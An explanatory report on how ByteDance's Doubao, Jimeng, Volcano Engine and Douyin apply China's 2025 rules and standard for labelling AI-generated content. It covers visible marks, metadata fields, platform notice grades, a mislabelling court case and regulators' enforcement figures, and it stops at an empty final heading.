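# How ByteDance labels AI-generated content under China's 2025 rules

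## What the labelling rules require

China requires online services to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The main requirements are in two documents. The Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Measures) set out who must label what. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting and issued them in March 2025 together with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the national broadcasting regulator. The national standard GB 45438-2025 (the standard) specifies how the labels must look and what data they must contain. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

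The prefix "GB" marks a mandatory standard, while "GB/T" marks a recommended one. Mandatory standards have nearly the authority of law, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology regulation. Article 11 of the Measures also requires service providers to follow mandatory standards.

The rules give ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, duties both as a provider of generation services, which create content with AI, and as the operator of a distribution platform. Its generation services include Doubao, a chatbot, and Jimeng, which makes images and videos. Jianying, a video editor and the Chinese sister app of CapCut, and Maoxiang (also called Catbox), an app for AI characters and stories, are also generation services when they create content with AI. Douyin, the short-video app,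 is a distribution platform because users publish content there.

The CAC classes ByteDance's two best-known products by role, with Doubao as a production platform and Douyin as a dissemination platform. Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, listed them this way in an article of 2 February 2026, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported a CAC summary with the same division in September 2026. The role depends on what a service does, so ByteDance has two sets of duties for a video that a user makes in Jimeng and posts on Douyin.

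### Visible and hidden labels

A visible label (officially "explicit") is a warning that users can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" on an image. A hidden label (officially "implicit") is a record in the file's data of where the content came from. Users do not readily notice it, but platforms and authorities can use it to check the content's origin.

Hidden labels take two forms. The Measures require a record in the file's metadata, which is information stored alongside the picture, sound or text. They also encourage, but do not require, a digital watermark, which is a signal embedded in the pixels or the sound itself.

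The two kinds of label have different scope because they rest on different articles of an older regulation, which AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) gives in English. "Deep synthesis" is the regulators' term for using deep learning, virtual reality and similar technology to create content. Article 17 of those provisions requires a conspicuous label from services that might confuse or mislead the public, and lists them:

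- dialogue and writing services that simulate a human author
- services that synthesise or imitate voices
- services that generate, swap or manipulate faces, or manipulate gestures
- realistic immersive scenes
- other services that generate information content or significantly alter it

Other deep synthesis services only have to offer a labelling function and tell users that they may use it. Article 4 of the Measures keeps this limit. Visible labels are meant to keep people from being misled, so they are required where people are likely to be misled.

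The metadata duty in Article 5 of the Measures is based on Article 16 of the 2022 provisions. That article covers everything that users produce or edit with a deep synthesis service, whether or not it could mislead anyone, and requires marks that do not affect use. The Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) therefore describes the visible label as conditional and the metadata label as universal.

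The limit on visible labels probably matters little for ByteDance. The last item on the list is very broad, and an annex to the standard names text-to-image, text-to-video, image-to-video and music generation as typical cases. A chatbot like Doubao and an image and video generator like Jimeng both fit the descriptions. The service must also be one that might confuse the public, but OCPL notes that the rules do not clearly define this condition, so its scope remains open. Article 9 allows files without a visible label for users who ask for them, but the metadata must stay.

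### What a visible label must look like

The detailed specifications are in the Standardization Administration of China's standard, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025). A text label must contain "人工智能" (artificial intelligence) or "AI", along with "生成" (generated), "合成" (synthesised) or both, so "AI生成" is enough. The same wording rule applies to spoken labels.

| Content | Form | Position | Size, length or clarity |
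|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a corner mark containing "AI" | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | Legible font and colour |
| Images | Words | Edge or corner | Legible font; characters at least 5% of the shorter side in height |
| Audio | Spoken notice, or the rhythm short-long, short-short | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
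| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frames; the end and middle are optional | Legible font; characters at least 5% of the shorter side in height; at least 2 seconds at normal playback speed |

On a vertical phone video of 1080 by 1920 pixels, the label's characters must be at least 54 pixels high. Showing the label for two seconds at the start would satisfy the standard's clause on video, whatever the video's length. Article 4 of the Measures also mentions a notice around the playing area.

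The audio rhythm spells "AI" in Morse code, with short-long for A and short-short for I. Yu explained that some clips are too short or otherwise unsuited for a spoken notice, and that labels in text and audio interrupt the audience more easily than labels in pictures. The corner mark for text has the same purpose, and Yu compared it to the "TM" on trademarks. The rhythm is short, but listeners have to know Morse code to understand it.

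Text and audio services can instead put the notice in the interface. The standard requires it to stay on display, either near the content or in a place such as the top, bottom or background of the screen, so a line at the foot of a chat window can cover a whole conversation. However, when a service lets users download, copy or export what it has generated, Article 4 requires the file itself to contain a visible label.

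### What the metadata record holds

The standard requires an extra metadata field whose name or keyword includes "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. Its value is a line of text with seven entries:

- `Label` holds the status of the content: 1 if it is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, and 3 if a platform suspects that it is.
- `ContentProducer` holds the name or code of the generation service's provider.
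- `ProduceID` holds the unique number that this provider gave the content.
- `ReservedCode1` is a space where the provider can store security information, such as a digital signature that protects the record against tampering.
- `ContentPropagator` holds the name or code of the distribution platform's provider.
- `PropagateID` holds the unique number that the platform gave the content.
- `ReservedCode2` is a space for the platform's own security information.

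The national cybersecurity standards committee published a companion guide to the provider codes on 14 March 2025, according to the official announcement on zgm.cn (2025).

When a generation service first writes the record, it fills the two distributor entries with its own name and number. For example, if a user makes a video in Jimeng and posts it on Douyin, the rules say the file should leave Jimeng with `Label` set to 1 and matching details in the producer and distributor entries. Douyin must then add its own name or code and its own content number. Because the standard allows only one such record per file, Douyin's details replace Jimeng's in the distributor entries, while the producer entries still identify Jimeng as the source.

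### Who has which duties

Generation services must add a metadata record to every file and a visible label wherever Article 17 requires one. Under Article 8, they must explain their labelling methods and styles in the user agreement. Article 12 requires them to submit material on their labelling when they register an algorithm with the authorities or undergo a security assessment.

The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (full text in AGORA, 2025) require distribution platforms to check users' uploads for the metadata record, place a prominent notice beside AI content, and write their own details into the file. Depending on the evidence, the notice takes one of three grades, which Inside Privacy (2025), a legal blog, calls confirmed, possible and suspected. Platforms must also provide a labelling function and remind users to declare AI content.

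Under Article 7, an app store reviewing an app must ask the developer whether it offers AI generation and, if it does, check the material on its labelling. ByteDance's apps therefore get an outside check before a store offers them, but the store does not have to test the labels in use.

Users who publish AI content must declare it and apply the platform's label. Article 10 also prohibits anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing labels, and from supplying tools or services for doing so.

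The Measures are less clear about what happens when labelling goes wrong. The Chinese law article *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* ("Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations") criticises them for overlap between the parties responsible for labelling, uneven standards for how those parties must carry out their duties, and missing remedies. It calls for a principle for handling incorrect labels. The Measures contain no appeal procedure for creators whose own work a platform has marked as suspected AI.

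The 2025 labelling rules do not set any fines. Article 13 leaves violations to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities, who act under other laws and regulations. The 2022 deep synthesis provisions are hardly more specific. Their Article 22 refers to "relevant laws and administrative regulations", with heavier penalties for serious consequences and criminal liability where the conduct is a crime. A company therefore cannot work out the penalty for a missing label from either text. China Daily (2026) reported that the actions the CAC announced in April 2026 included inquiries, orders to rectify and warnings.

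### Why the regulator chose this design

In the February 2026 article, Yu defended three decisions that make the system cheaper to run. Each also makes it easier for AI content to circulate without a label or a full history.

The CAC made metadata compulsory and left watermarks optional. Yu acknowledged that the industry regards watermarking as robust, but wrote that it requires more technical skill than many small and medium-sized platforms have. The CAC had similarly said in a March 2025 question-and-answer document that watermarking media files and hiding labels inside text were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reproduces the document.

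Metadata is simple to write, but OCPL points out that a screenshot, a format conversion, an export from editing software or a new upload can remove the whole record. The reserved entries do not solve this problem, because a signature can expose changes only to a record that is still in the file. Compulsory watermarks would have made the label harder to remove, but strong compression, or using AI to regenerate an image, can destroy those too. Yu listed watermarking among the techniques that the authorities will keep developing.

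The record also includes only the most recent distribution platform. Yu wrote that a full list of the platforms that had carried a file would make tracing easier but would increase the cost of transmission, storage and processing. If a video moves from Douyin to a second platform and then to a third, an intact record shows only the original generator and the third platform. An investigator who wants to know where the video first spread has to look elsewhere, such as in the platforms' own logs.

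Platforms have no duty to detect AI content that arrives without a label. Yu said this is because their ability to recognise such content is limited, and described a low-cost combination in which users declare AI content and platforms identify traces of it. Smaller platforms therefore do not have to build or buy detection systems.

OCPL describes platforms as having to detect AI content actively, but the wording of Article 6 fits Yu's reading better. The article requires a platform to add a "suspected" notice when it detects a visible label or other traces of AI, but sets no minimum for how much it must find. The standard specifies the height of the characters on a label but not how accurate detection must be. A separate practice guide covers detection, but it is not binding, and OCPL considers it vague. On Yu's reading, a user who crops the label out of an image, strips the metadata and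 declares nothing has broken the rules, but the platform does not break them by failing to notice.

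## How Doubao and Jimeng label what they generate

In the February 2026 article that Geopolitechs translated, Yu Yonghe of the CAC wrote that Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen, Wenxin and other large generation services had labelled more than 150 billion items of text, images, audio and video in about four months. They had also given users more than 1 billion files containing labels. Yu called these figures preliminary and gave no separate number for ByteDance.

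There were therefore about 150 labelled items for every labelled file, probably because most of the items were chat replies that users read on screen and never saved. The count excludes unlabelled AI content, so it cannot be used to calculate the share of Doubao's output that is labelled.

The most detailed technical information comes from Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud arm, which sells other businesses access to the company's models. Its documents show which labels ByteDance's systems can add to a file, but the Doubao and Jimeng apps may use different settings.

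### The notice in the interface

The first label a user may see is a permanent line of text in the app, which suits a chatbot like Doubao. Spoken notices would be more intrusive, because a voice assistant that relied on them would have to repeat them in every round of interaction. The standard from the Standardization Administration of China counts the beginning and end of the audio separately for each round.

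Jimeng cannot rely on its interface in the same way, because images and videos need a mark on the picture itself. Volcano Engine's documentation covers only files, so it does not establish what notice either app displays on screen.

### The visible mark on the output

A developer's copy of Volcano Engine's *即梦AI-图片生成4.0-接口文档(公测)* (2025), which documents several image models "of the same origin" as Jimeng's, describes a visible mark that business customers can switch on. By default, the mark reads "AI生成" (AI-generated) and appears in the lower right corner. Customers can move it to another corner, make it more transparent, or change the text to the English "Generated by AI" or their own wording.

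The default labeling setting differs between ByteDance's models. Kingsoft Cloud and APIYI, which resell access to the models, document the setting for Seedream, an image model in the Doubao family, and Seedance 2.0, the video model now in both the Doubao and Jimeng apps.

| Model | Documentation | Visible mark | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jimeng image models 3.0, 3.1 and 4.0 | Volcano Engine | "AI生成", "Generated by AI" or the customer's own text | Off |
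| Doubao Seedream 4.5 | Kingsoft Cloud | "AI生成" at the lower right | On |
| Seedance 2.0 | APIYI | "AI生成" | Off |

Having the mark off by default does not in itself break the rules. According to Volcano Engine's *生成式AI安全白皮书* (2025), a white paper on generative AI security, customers who offer AI generation to the public must meet the labelling requirements themselves, and Volcano Engine's model platform gives them the means to do so. A customer could, for example, leave the mark off and add its own. ByteDance offers Doubao and Jimeng to the public directly, so it must label their output itself.

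Some settings would produce a label that does not comply. The standard requires the Chinese characters "生成" or "合成", so "Generated by AI" is not enough on its own. A customer could also make the mark fully transparent. The documentation includes neither the text size nor a setting to change it, so readers cannot tell from it whether the mark reaches the 5% minimum.

### The record in the file

For the Jimeng image models 3.0 and 3.1, Volcano Engine lets customers fill in four metadata entries: the producer, the producer's number for the image, the distributor and the distributor's number. The documentation cites the Measures and the standard as the basis for this record, but all four entries are optional.

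There is no setting for `Label`, the entry that marks content as AI-generated. Volcano Engine may fill it in automatically, since everything these models return is AI-generated. Volcano Engine updated the page for the newer model 4.0 on 22 September 2025, three weeks after the rules took effect, but the page has no metadata settings. It is unclear from the page whether the system writes the record automatically or does not write one.

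Anyone who has a file can check whether it contains the record. For PNG images and MP4 videos, Volcano Engine refers customers to an online platform for AI content labels. For JPEG images, customers need a viewer that opens the APP11 segment, a block of the file reserved for extra data. The same methods should work on files from the Jimeng app, so journalists and researchers can test them without ByteDance's help.

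ByteDance's cloud software can also read the label. Volcano Engine's *自定义可查询的 meta 字段*, a page for customers of its image-hosting service, lists `aigc.Label` among the image details they can retrieve.

### Worked example: a vertical clip from Jimeng

Suppose a user makes a 1080 by 1920 pixel video in Jimeng. The clip lasts 15 seconds, the longest setting APIYI lists for Seedance 2.0. The text of its visible label must be at least 54 pixels high (0.05 × 1080).

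In a typical font, "AI生成" at this height is about 160 pixels wide, so the label covers less than half a percent of the picture. A label is required for the first 2 seconds, and the other 13 seconds can be unlabeled.

The metadata record could look like this when the file leaves Jimeng:

```
{"AIGC":{
  "Label":"1",
  "ContentProducer":"INVENTED-PROVIDER",
  "ProduceID":"INVENTED-0001",
  "ReservedCode1":"",
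  "ContentPropagator":"INVENTED-PROVIDER",
  "PropagateID":"INVENTED-0001",
  "ReservedCode2":""
}}
```

The field names and the value 1 come from the standard. The provider code and content number are invented placeholders for ByteDance's real ones. The distributor entries repeat the producer's details because no platform has distributed the clip yet.

The two reserved entries are empty here because security information is optional. The standard gives a 40-character string as an example signature for the first entry, but Volcano Engine's documented settings do not include that entry.

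### What survives a download, copy or export

The clip must still have both labels when the user downloads it, but ordinary editing can then remove them. Cutting the first two seconds removes a label that appears only there, and the metadata survives only if the editing software copies it into the new file.

Editing can also make a label too small. If the user places the vertical clip inside a horizontal video of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the clip has to shrink to a height of 1080 pixels to fit. This shrinks the label from 54 to about 30 pixels, but the minimum for the new video is still 54.

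*一本学通AI绘画与视频生成*, a Tsinghua University Press textbook on making images and videos with ByteDance's apps, describes how users save content from Doubao. They press "download original image" on the website or "save" in the phone app. The website button downloads the image that the user has opened, so "original" does not imply "unlabelled". The textbook does not mention AI labels in the saved files.

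Music is more complicated. Doubao's music comes with a picture and downloads as an MP4 video, so the textbook tells users to extract the sound in Jianying before adding it to another video, then cut the end of the music to match that video's length. Extracting the sound would remove a text label in the picture, and cutting the end would remove a spoken notice or Morse rhythm placed there. A notice at the beginning would survive both steps.

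It is less clear whether Article 4 requires a label on copied text. The article covers copying as well as downloading, but it requires the label to be in the "file", and a paragraph copied from a Doubao reply into an email is not obviously a file. A label at the bottom of the chat window is not copied with the text, so to be safe, Doubao would have to add a few words such as "AI生成" to whatever the user copies.

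Doubao also has a tool that could remove a visible label. Users paint over part of an image, and the software erases that part and fills in the background. The textbook lists removing watermarks as a common use but does not recommend erasing AI labels, and Article 10 of the Measures prohibits doing so maliciously. The edited image is new output from an AI service, so Doubao has to label it again.

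### Files without the visible label

Article 9 of the Measures, whose Chinese text is in *9月起施行！网信办发布AI生成合成内容标识办法*, allows a generation service to supply a file without the visible label. The procedure has three parts:

1. The user asks for the file.
2. The service makes clear in its user agreement that the user is now responsible for labelling the content and for how it is used.
3. The service supplies the file and keeps logs, including information about who received it, for at least six months.

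A designer might use this exception for a poster that would look worse with text in the corner. The designer would still have to declare the poster as AI-generated and apply the platform's label when publishing it online. The metadata stays in the file, so a platform can still recognise the poster if the designer forgets. The service can refuse the request, because Article 9 allows it to provide such files but does not require it to.

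It is not established whether Doubao, Jimeng or their paid plans offer downloads without the compulsory label. An advertisement for downloads "without a watermark" would not prove that they do, because the watermark could be a brand logo. A logo that reads "即梦AI" (Jimeng AI) contains "AI" but neither "生成" (generated) nor "合成" (synthesized), so it does not count as the compulsory label and ByteDance can remove it freely. ByteDance can remove the words "AI生成" (AI-generated) only under Article 9.

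In Volcano Engine's documentation, the setting that adds "AI生成" ("AI-generated") to an image is called `add_logo`, so the label is easy to confuse with a company logo. The setting is off by default, but it is meant for businesses that have to label content for their own users, so the default does not show that Jimeng's users can get unlabelled files.

### Seedance 2.0 and the check on real faces

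ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026 and made it available in Doubao and Jimeng. The model generates video with sound from any mix of text, images, video and audio. Its videos were so realistic that the use of real people's faces became an urgent problem.

The Doubao and Jimeng phone apps let users appear in their own videos only after an identity check. 心月 (2026) reported in *字节发布Seedance 2.0,豆包、即梦官宣接入* that users first have to record their voice and a video of themselves, and that the app then creates a digital double of them for use in AI videos. Doubao's desktop and web versions and Jimeng's website had no such check and did not accept real faces. According to the Tsinghua textbook, ByteDance blocked photos and videos of real people as source material to protect privacy and prevent deepfakes.

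The identity check protects people from having their faces used by others, while the label shows viewers that the video is artificial, so a video of a user's own digital double still needs both a visible label and a metadata record. 心月's launch report mentions neither, and the CAC took action against Jimeng less than three months later.

ByteDance was more specific about labels when it released Seedance 2.0 abroad. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported in March that videos made with the model in CapCut would carry visible watermarks and Content Credentials, a record of a file's origin that follows the industry standard C2PA. ByteDance also announced "advanced invisible watermarking" to recognise videos after users had shared or altered them. The release began in seven countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Vietnam, so the announcement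 does not cover Jimeng in China.

### Does Jimeng also use a digital watermark?

In *The Label Mandate*, Xiong, a commentator on Chinese technology, wrote that Jimeng uses frequency-domain watermarking, which makes its mark resistant to editing and screen recording. Xiong gave no source, and no confirmation from ByteDance is known. The article also wrongly describes the standard as requiring metadata to survive compression. Volcano Engine's white paper mentions only visible labels and metadata in its passage on labelling.

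To add a frequency-domain watermark, software splits a picture into coarse and fine patterns. It makes some of these patterns slightly stronger or weaker to encode a number, then turns the result back into pixels. Viewers do not notice the change, but a detector can split the picture into patterns again and read the number.

If someone removes the metadata from the Jimeng clip and cuts its first two seconds, a watermark in the remaining frames could still identify it. But a watermark can usually hold only a short code, so the provider needs a database to link that code to the details a metadata record would contain.

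How much editing a watermark survives depends on the method. *UniMark* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of labelling tools, built at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, that uses neural networks to hide watermarks in images and video. The paper describes these marks as robust against cropping, resizing and missing frames, and the toolkit includes a test of image watermarks against 25 kinds of distortion, such as compression and blurring. ByteDance has published no comparable results for Jimeng. Outsiders cannot easily test how well Jimeng's watermarks survive editing, because reading a hidden watermark usually requires the provider's own detector.

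## How Douyin labels what users upload

Douyin asked its users to label AI content more than two years before the Measures took effect. On 9 May 2023, it told creators, livestreamers, other users and advertisers to mark it with a label the app provided, as Dou reported in *China's TikTok Asks Content Creators to Be Honest About Using AI* (2023). The rule covered videos, images, text and livestreams hosted by digital avatars. Douyin also held publishers responsible for the consequences of the AI content they posted, according to Sixth Tone's *Amid AI Content Boom in China, Douyin Vows Greater Scrutiny*.

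That rule depended on creators being honest. To recognise AI content without their help, Douyin needed generation services to write a record into the files they produced, in a format Douyin could read. Global Times' *Douyin asks publishers to clearly mark AI-generated content* (2023) reported that Douyin called for a unified industry data standard when it announced the rule.

Douyin later published its own standard for labels and metadata. According to Feng's *TikTok automatically tags external AI-generated content*, the rest of the industry had not adopted it by May 2024. TikTok had just begun to label content from other companies' AI services by reading its metadata, and Douyin was working separately on similar technology. Douyin could not make its competitors add the metadata it wanted to read, but the mandatory standard of 2025 required them to.

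### The functions announced in September 2025

Douyin announced two labelling functions on 1 September 2025, the day the Measures took effect. MLex's *Douyin, WeChat among major Chinese platforms to roll out AI labels* (2025) described one as covering labels users can see and the other as covering identifiers in the metadata. Creators use the first to add an AI label when they post, and Douyin uses the second to read the metadata of uploaded files and add its own details.

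SiliconANGLE's *China's top social media platforms take steps to comply* (2025) reported that Douyin was "encouraging" users to label every AI-generated video. That is weaker than the duty in the Measures. In May 2026 Douyin issued rules under which creators should label anything they make with the app's AI effects or another company's AI tools.

The fullest description of the system is in Douyin's own announcement for the first anniversary of the Measures, *抖音关于落实《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》一周年工作成效的公告* (2026). By then Douyin had also built a set of models to detect AI content. It listed these changes for users:

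- The option to declare AI content is now on the first page of the posting screen.
- If the metadata or other signals point to AI, the app recommends that the user declare it.
- In some cases, a pop-up reminds users who have declared nothing. Douyin did not specify which cases.
- Viewers can report a video under the complaint category "未进行AI标识" (no AI label). Douyin checks the report and adds a label if it is correct.
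- If a user makes and publishes AI content directly in Douyin, the app adds the visible label itself.

Douyin also wrote that it was checking older posts for missing or incorrect labels. According to Xiong, it runs "red-blue" exercises to improve its detection, in which internal teams compete over ways of evading the system. Douyin's announcement did not include an error rate or the number of videos it had labelled.

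### The wording and position of the label

Creators must add the label "内容由AI生成" (content generated by AI). Douyin's local-services business, which promotes restaurants, hotels and similar firms, requires the same words in its revised rules, which Ziniu News reported in December in *抖音生活服务升级AIGC创作规范* (2026).

Those rules prohibit some AI videos even if they are labeled. Creators may not use AI to fake a queue outside a restaurant, or have a virtual person review a meal that nobody ate. They may use it to improve the lighting of real footage. Penalties range from a warning to limits on posting.

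Xiong describes a small, semi-transparent label in the lower left corner of the video, with the words "This work contains AI-generated content". This is the only available description of the label's position on screen, and Xiong's article contains errors on other points. The wording differs from that in Douyin's rules, so Douyin may use more than one label or may have changed the text.

The Measures require a platform to put a "prominent" notice around the published content, but they do not specify a corner. It is debatable whether small, semi-transparent text is prominent. However, a label that Douyin displays over the video can stay on screen after the first two seconds, which is an advantage over a mark in the opening frames.

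### The three-way test

Article 6 of the Measures, in the full text on zgm.cn, sets out how a platform chooses the notice. Douyin has to take the evidence in this order:

1. It checks the file's metadata for a hidden label. If the metadata clearly marks the content as AI-generated, the notice must state this as a fact.
2. If there is no hidden label but the user declares the content as AI-generated, the notice must state that it may be.
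3. If there is no hidden label and no declaration, but Douyin detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice must state that the content is suspected to be AI-generated.

In all three cases Douyin must also add its details to the metadata record, with the matching value for `Label`:

| Evidence | Status in the notice | `Label` |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden label in the metadata | AI-generated | 1 |
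| User's declaration only | Possibly AI-generated | 2 |
| Visible label or other traces only | Suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

If Douyin finds none of this evidence, it adds no notice, and it has no duty to search until it finds some.

When a user declares that a post is AI-generated, Douyin labels it only "possibly AI-generated", probably because the platform cannot verify the claim, whereas metadata normally comes from the service that generated the content. The label therefore depends on the type of evidence, not on how much of the content is AI-generated. For example, a film made entirely with AI can be labelled "possibly AI-generated", while a real photograph with an AI-generated background can be labelled "AI-generated" because its metadata survived.

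Douyin's wording does not follow these grades exactly. Creators add the label "内容由AI生成", which contains no "possibly", to content that may have no metadata record. The label on declared content is therefore more definite than Article 6 requires. It is unclear whether Douyin also displays a separate "possibly" notice.

For the third case, Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) mentions a cautionary tag on suspected AI content. This detail comes from an AI-generated digest attached to the article, and the digest does not give the tag's wording.

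Article 6 also does not clearly cover files that another platform has labeled as possibly AI-generated. Suppose a user declares a video as AI-generated on Weibo, Weibo sets `Label` to 2 ("possibly"), and someone then uploads the file to Douyin. The second and third cases do not apply because the file has a hidden label. The first case does not quite apply either, because the label does not clearly mark the video as AI-generated. Keeping the "possibly" grade would be the natural solution, but the article does not provide for it.

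### Worked example: the Jimeng clip arrives on Douyin

The 15-second clip from the previous section left Jimeng with `Label` set to 1. If the user posts that file unchanged, Douyin finds the record, so the first case applies. Douyin must add a notice stating that the clip is AI-generated, even if the user declares nothing.

Douyin then replaces the distributor entries. The record could now look like this, again with invented codes and numbers:

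```
{"AIGC":{
  "Label":"1",
  "ContentProducer":"INVENTED-PROVIDER",
  "ProduceID":"INVENTED-0001",
  "ReservedCode1":"",
  "ContentPropagator":"INVENTED-PLATFORM",
  "PropagateID":"INVENTED-0002",
  "ReservedCode2":""
}}
```

Now suppose that the user first opens the clip in an editor that re-encodes the video and does not copy the metadata. Douyin receives a file with no record, and the result depends on what else is left:

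- If the user declares the clip, the second case applies. Douyin sets `Label` to 2.
- If the user declares nothing but "AI生成" is still visible in the first two seconds, Douyin can detect those words. The third case applies, and Douyin sets `Label` to 3.
- If the user has also cut the first two seconds, Douyin has to rely on its detection models or on a viewer's complaint. If the models find traces of AI, the third case applies again. If they find nothing and nobody complains, the clip appears without a notice.

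A digital watermark could help in the last situation only if Jimeng adds one and Douyin has the detector for it. Because the same company owns both services, Douyin could in principle also compare uploads with videos Jimeng generated, but its announcement does not mention this.

Losing the metadata also makes the clip harder to trace, even if Douyin adds the correct notice. Article 6 does not require Douyin to find out which service made the clip, so the new record can lead an investigator to the post on Douyin but not to Jimeng or the clip's original number.

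### Human work labelled as AI

Xiong writes, without giving figures, that platforms' detection systems also sometimes flag human work as AI-generated, which frustrates digital artists who use sophisticated editing tools.

A creator may lose viewers or credibility because of an incorrect "suspected" notice. The consequences are worse if the platform also punishes the creator for failing to declare AI content, as happened in a Beijing Internet Court case that CCTV News reported in *原创内容被判"AI生成未标识" 用户把平台告了* (2026). The report does not name the platform, and the case concerned a short written answer, not a video.

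The platform decided the answer contained undeclared AI content, hid it, and barred the user from posting for a day. The user insisted the work was original, appealed to the platform, and sued when the appeal failed. In court, the platform argued that both software and human reviewers had identified the text as AI-generated. It refused to explain how, saying its methods were trade secrets.

A person who claims to have written something would normally have to support the claim, for example with drafts, but the court did not expect this for a short answer written on the spot. It accepted that the platform's user contract allowed the platform to check for AI content and act on the result, but held that the result needed a reasonable basis. Since only the platform had access to the algorithm and its output, it had to supply evidence or an explanation. It supplied neither, so it was in breach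 of contract. The court ordered it to restore the answer and delete the violation from its records.

The same reasoning could help a creator on Douyin. But people who film and edit a video, unlike those who write a short text, often still have the raw footage or project file, so a court might expect them to produce it. The ruling also concerned a penalty, so a creator who objects only to a "suspected" notice would have to persuade a court that the notice itself breached the contract.

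Another possible argument rests on Article 10 of the Measures, which prohibits harming other people's legitimate rights through improper labelling. It is unclear whether this covers accidental mislabelling by a platform's software.

Douyin has set up a complaint category for unlabeled AI content, but its anniversary announcement does not mention a way to contest an incorrect label. A general appeal function may cover such cases. After the ruling, Zhao Changxin, a vice-president of the Beijing Internet Court, recommended that platforms tell users why they were penalized, offer a convenient appeal channel and review appeals promptly.

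### How many labels platforms have added

By one count, there are more than 220 million notices across Douyin, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu, Weibo and other platforms. The original source of the figure is unclear, and there is no separate number for Douyin. The total also does not measure how much AI content went without a notice.

More figures come from a wider CAC drive to tag several types of short video, including AI content. China Daily reported that the CAC began the drive because platforms used inconsistent labels, so fictional stories, staged marketing and AI content were reaching the public unmarked. The regulator wanted to make tagging a compulsory step in posting and to have platforms tag older videos too.

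In March 2026 the CAC told 12 large platforms, including Douyin, to test and improve their tagging tools. In May it extended the requirement to all video platforms. CCTV News listed the six compulsory options in *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026), and found in a test that Douyin offered all of them:

- contains fictional or acted content
- contains AI-generated content
- contains marketing information
- reposted content
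- personal opinion
- no tag needed

The last option is for videos of real life, and viewers do not see it. Users must choose an option before they can post. If they can choose only one, the maker of an AI-generated advertisement could select "marketing information" and leave out the AI tag, although Article 10 would still require them to declare the AI content.

The CAC has published three sets of results:

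| Published in 2026 | Period | Videos removed | Accounts penalised | Tags added or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | About one month | Over 37,000 | Over 3,400 | Over 600,000 |
| May | Since January | Over 520,000 | Over 68,000 | Not given |
| July | About two months | Over 241,000 | Over 21,000 | Over 1.275 million |

The March figures cover Douyin, Kuaishou, Tencent, Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and Weibo together. According to MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026), the removed videos included AI-generated content, fictional scenes and staged marketing. The May figures, from Yicai Global (2026), cover fake, misleading and hard-to-verify videos. The two sets of figures cover overlapping periods, so the rows cannot simply be added up.

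The July figures are for "major platforms", and the CAC did not name Douyin. In its notice, which TMTPost published in *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026), the CAC counts every kind of missing or incorrect tag. All the example cases are staged scenes, such as a supposed single father delivering takeaway meals with his child, and the CAC does not describe any of them as AI-generated.

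## How regulators and journalists have checked the labels

Southern Metropolis Daily, a Guangzhou newspaper, ran the first outside test in September 2025, within weeks of the rules taking effect. It reviewed 20 apps and uploaded AI content to distribution platforms without declaring it. After a day, Weibo and the question-and-answer site Zhihu had still not identified the content as AI-generated.

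Yu Yonghe interprets the rules as not requiring platforms to search for traces other than metadata. If that is right, whether the two platforms broke the rules depends on whether the files still held their metadata.

No known test gives a detection rate for Douyin. The Weibo and Zhihu results cannot substitute for one, because Douyin has its own detection software. Audits of TikTok cannot either, because TikTok is a separate app that operates under other countries' rules.

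Such a test would be easy to set up. Uploading an unchanged Jimeng file without a declaration would show whether Douyin reads its sister service's metadata, which is Douyin's clearest duty. Uploading a copy without the metadata would test Douyin's detection models, but a poor result would not prove a breach.

### Later spot checks

OCPL reviewed the system after about ten months and found that unlabelled AI videos still circulated on large platforms, though its examples are from ByteDance's competitors. In February 2026 a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk saw many unlabelled AI videos on Xiaohongshu, and in early June OCPL's author, Zilan Qian, found more there and on WeChat's video channels.

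These observations had no fixed sample, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. They probably also leave out the most convincing videos, since a researcher scrolling through a feed notices only what looks artificial.

Partly edited footage is especially hard for software to recognise. OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on images made entirely with AI but 55% on real images that AI had partly changed. Douyin has to deal with the same kind of material, such as real footage of a restaurant with an AI-generated crowd.

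### Jimeng's files for paying users

OCPL also compared how ByteDance's generation services handle visible labels. Jimeng gives free users watermarked files and lets paying subscribers download files without a watermark. OCPL treats this as a commercial use of the exception in Article 9.

The Measures do not regulate price, so charging for such files is not in itself a breach, but Jimeng would still have to meet the article's conditions. Outsiders can check the user agreement and the metadata, but only ByteDance and the authorities can check the logs.

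OCPL calls the subscribers' files "unlabelled" but does not give the wording of the missing mark or report a check of the metadata. The mark could therefore be the compulsory "AI生成", a brand logo or both.

Two other ByteDance services take different approaches:

- Dramart (火山剧创平台), Volcano Engine's service for making short AI dramas, directs users to a watermark-free option and explains the legal requirements to them.
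- ByteDance's overseas service for Seedance 2.0 leaves the watermark out by default, according to OCPL. People in China can still reach it, so its videos can return to Chinese platforms without a visible label.

The overseas finding does not match ByteDance's March 2026 announcement that Seedance videos made in CapCut would have visible watermarks. OCPL may have looked at a different service, or the settings may have changed.

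### The action of 28 April 2026

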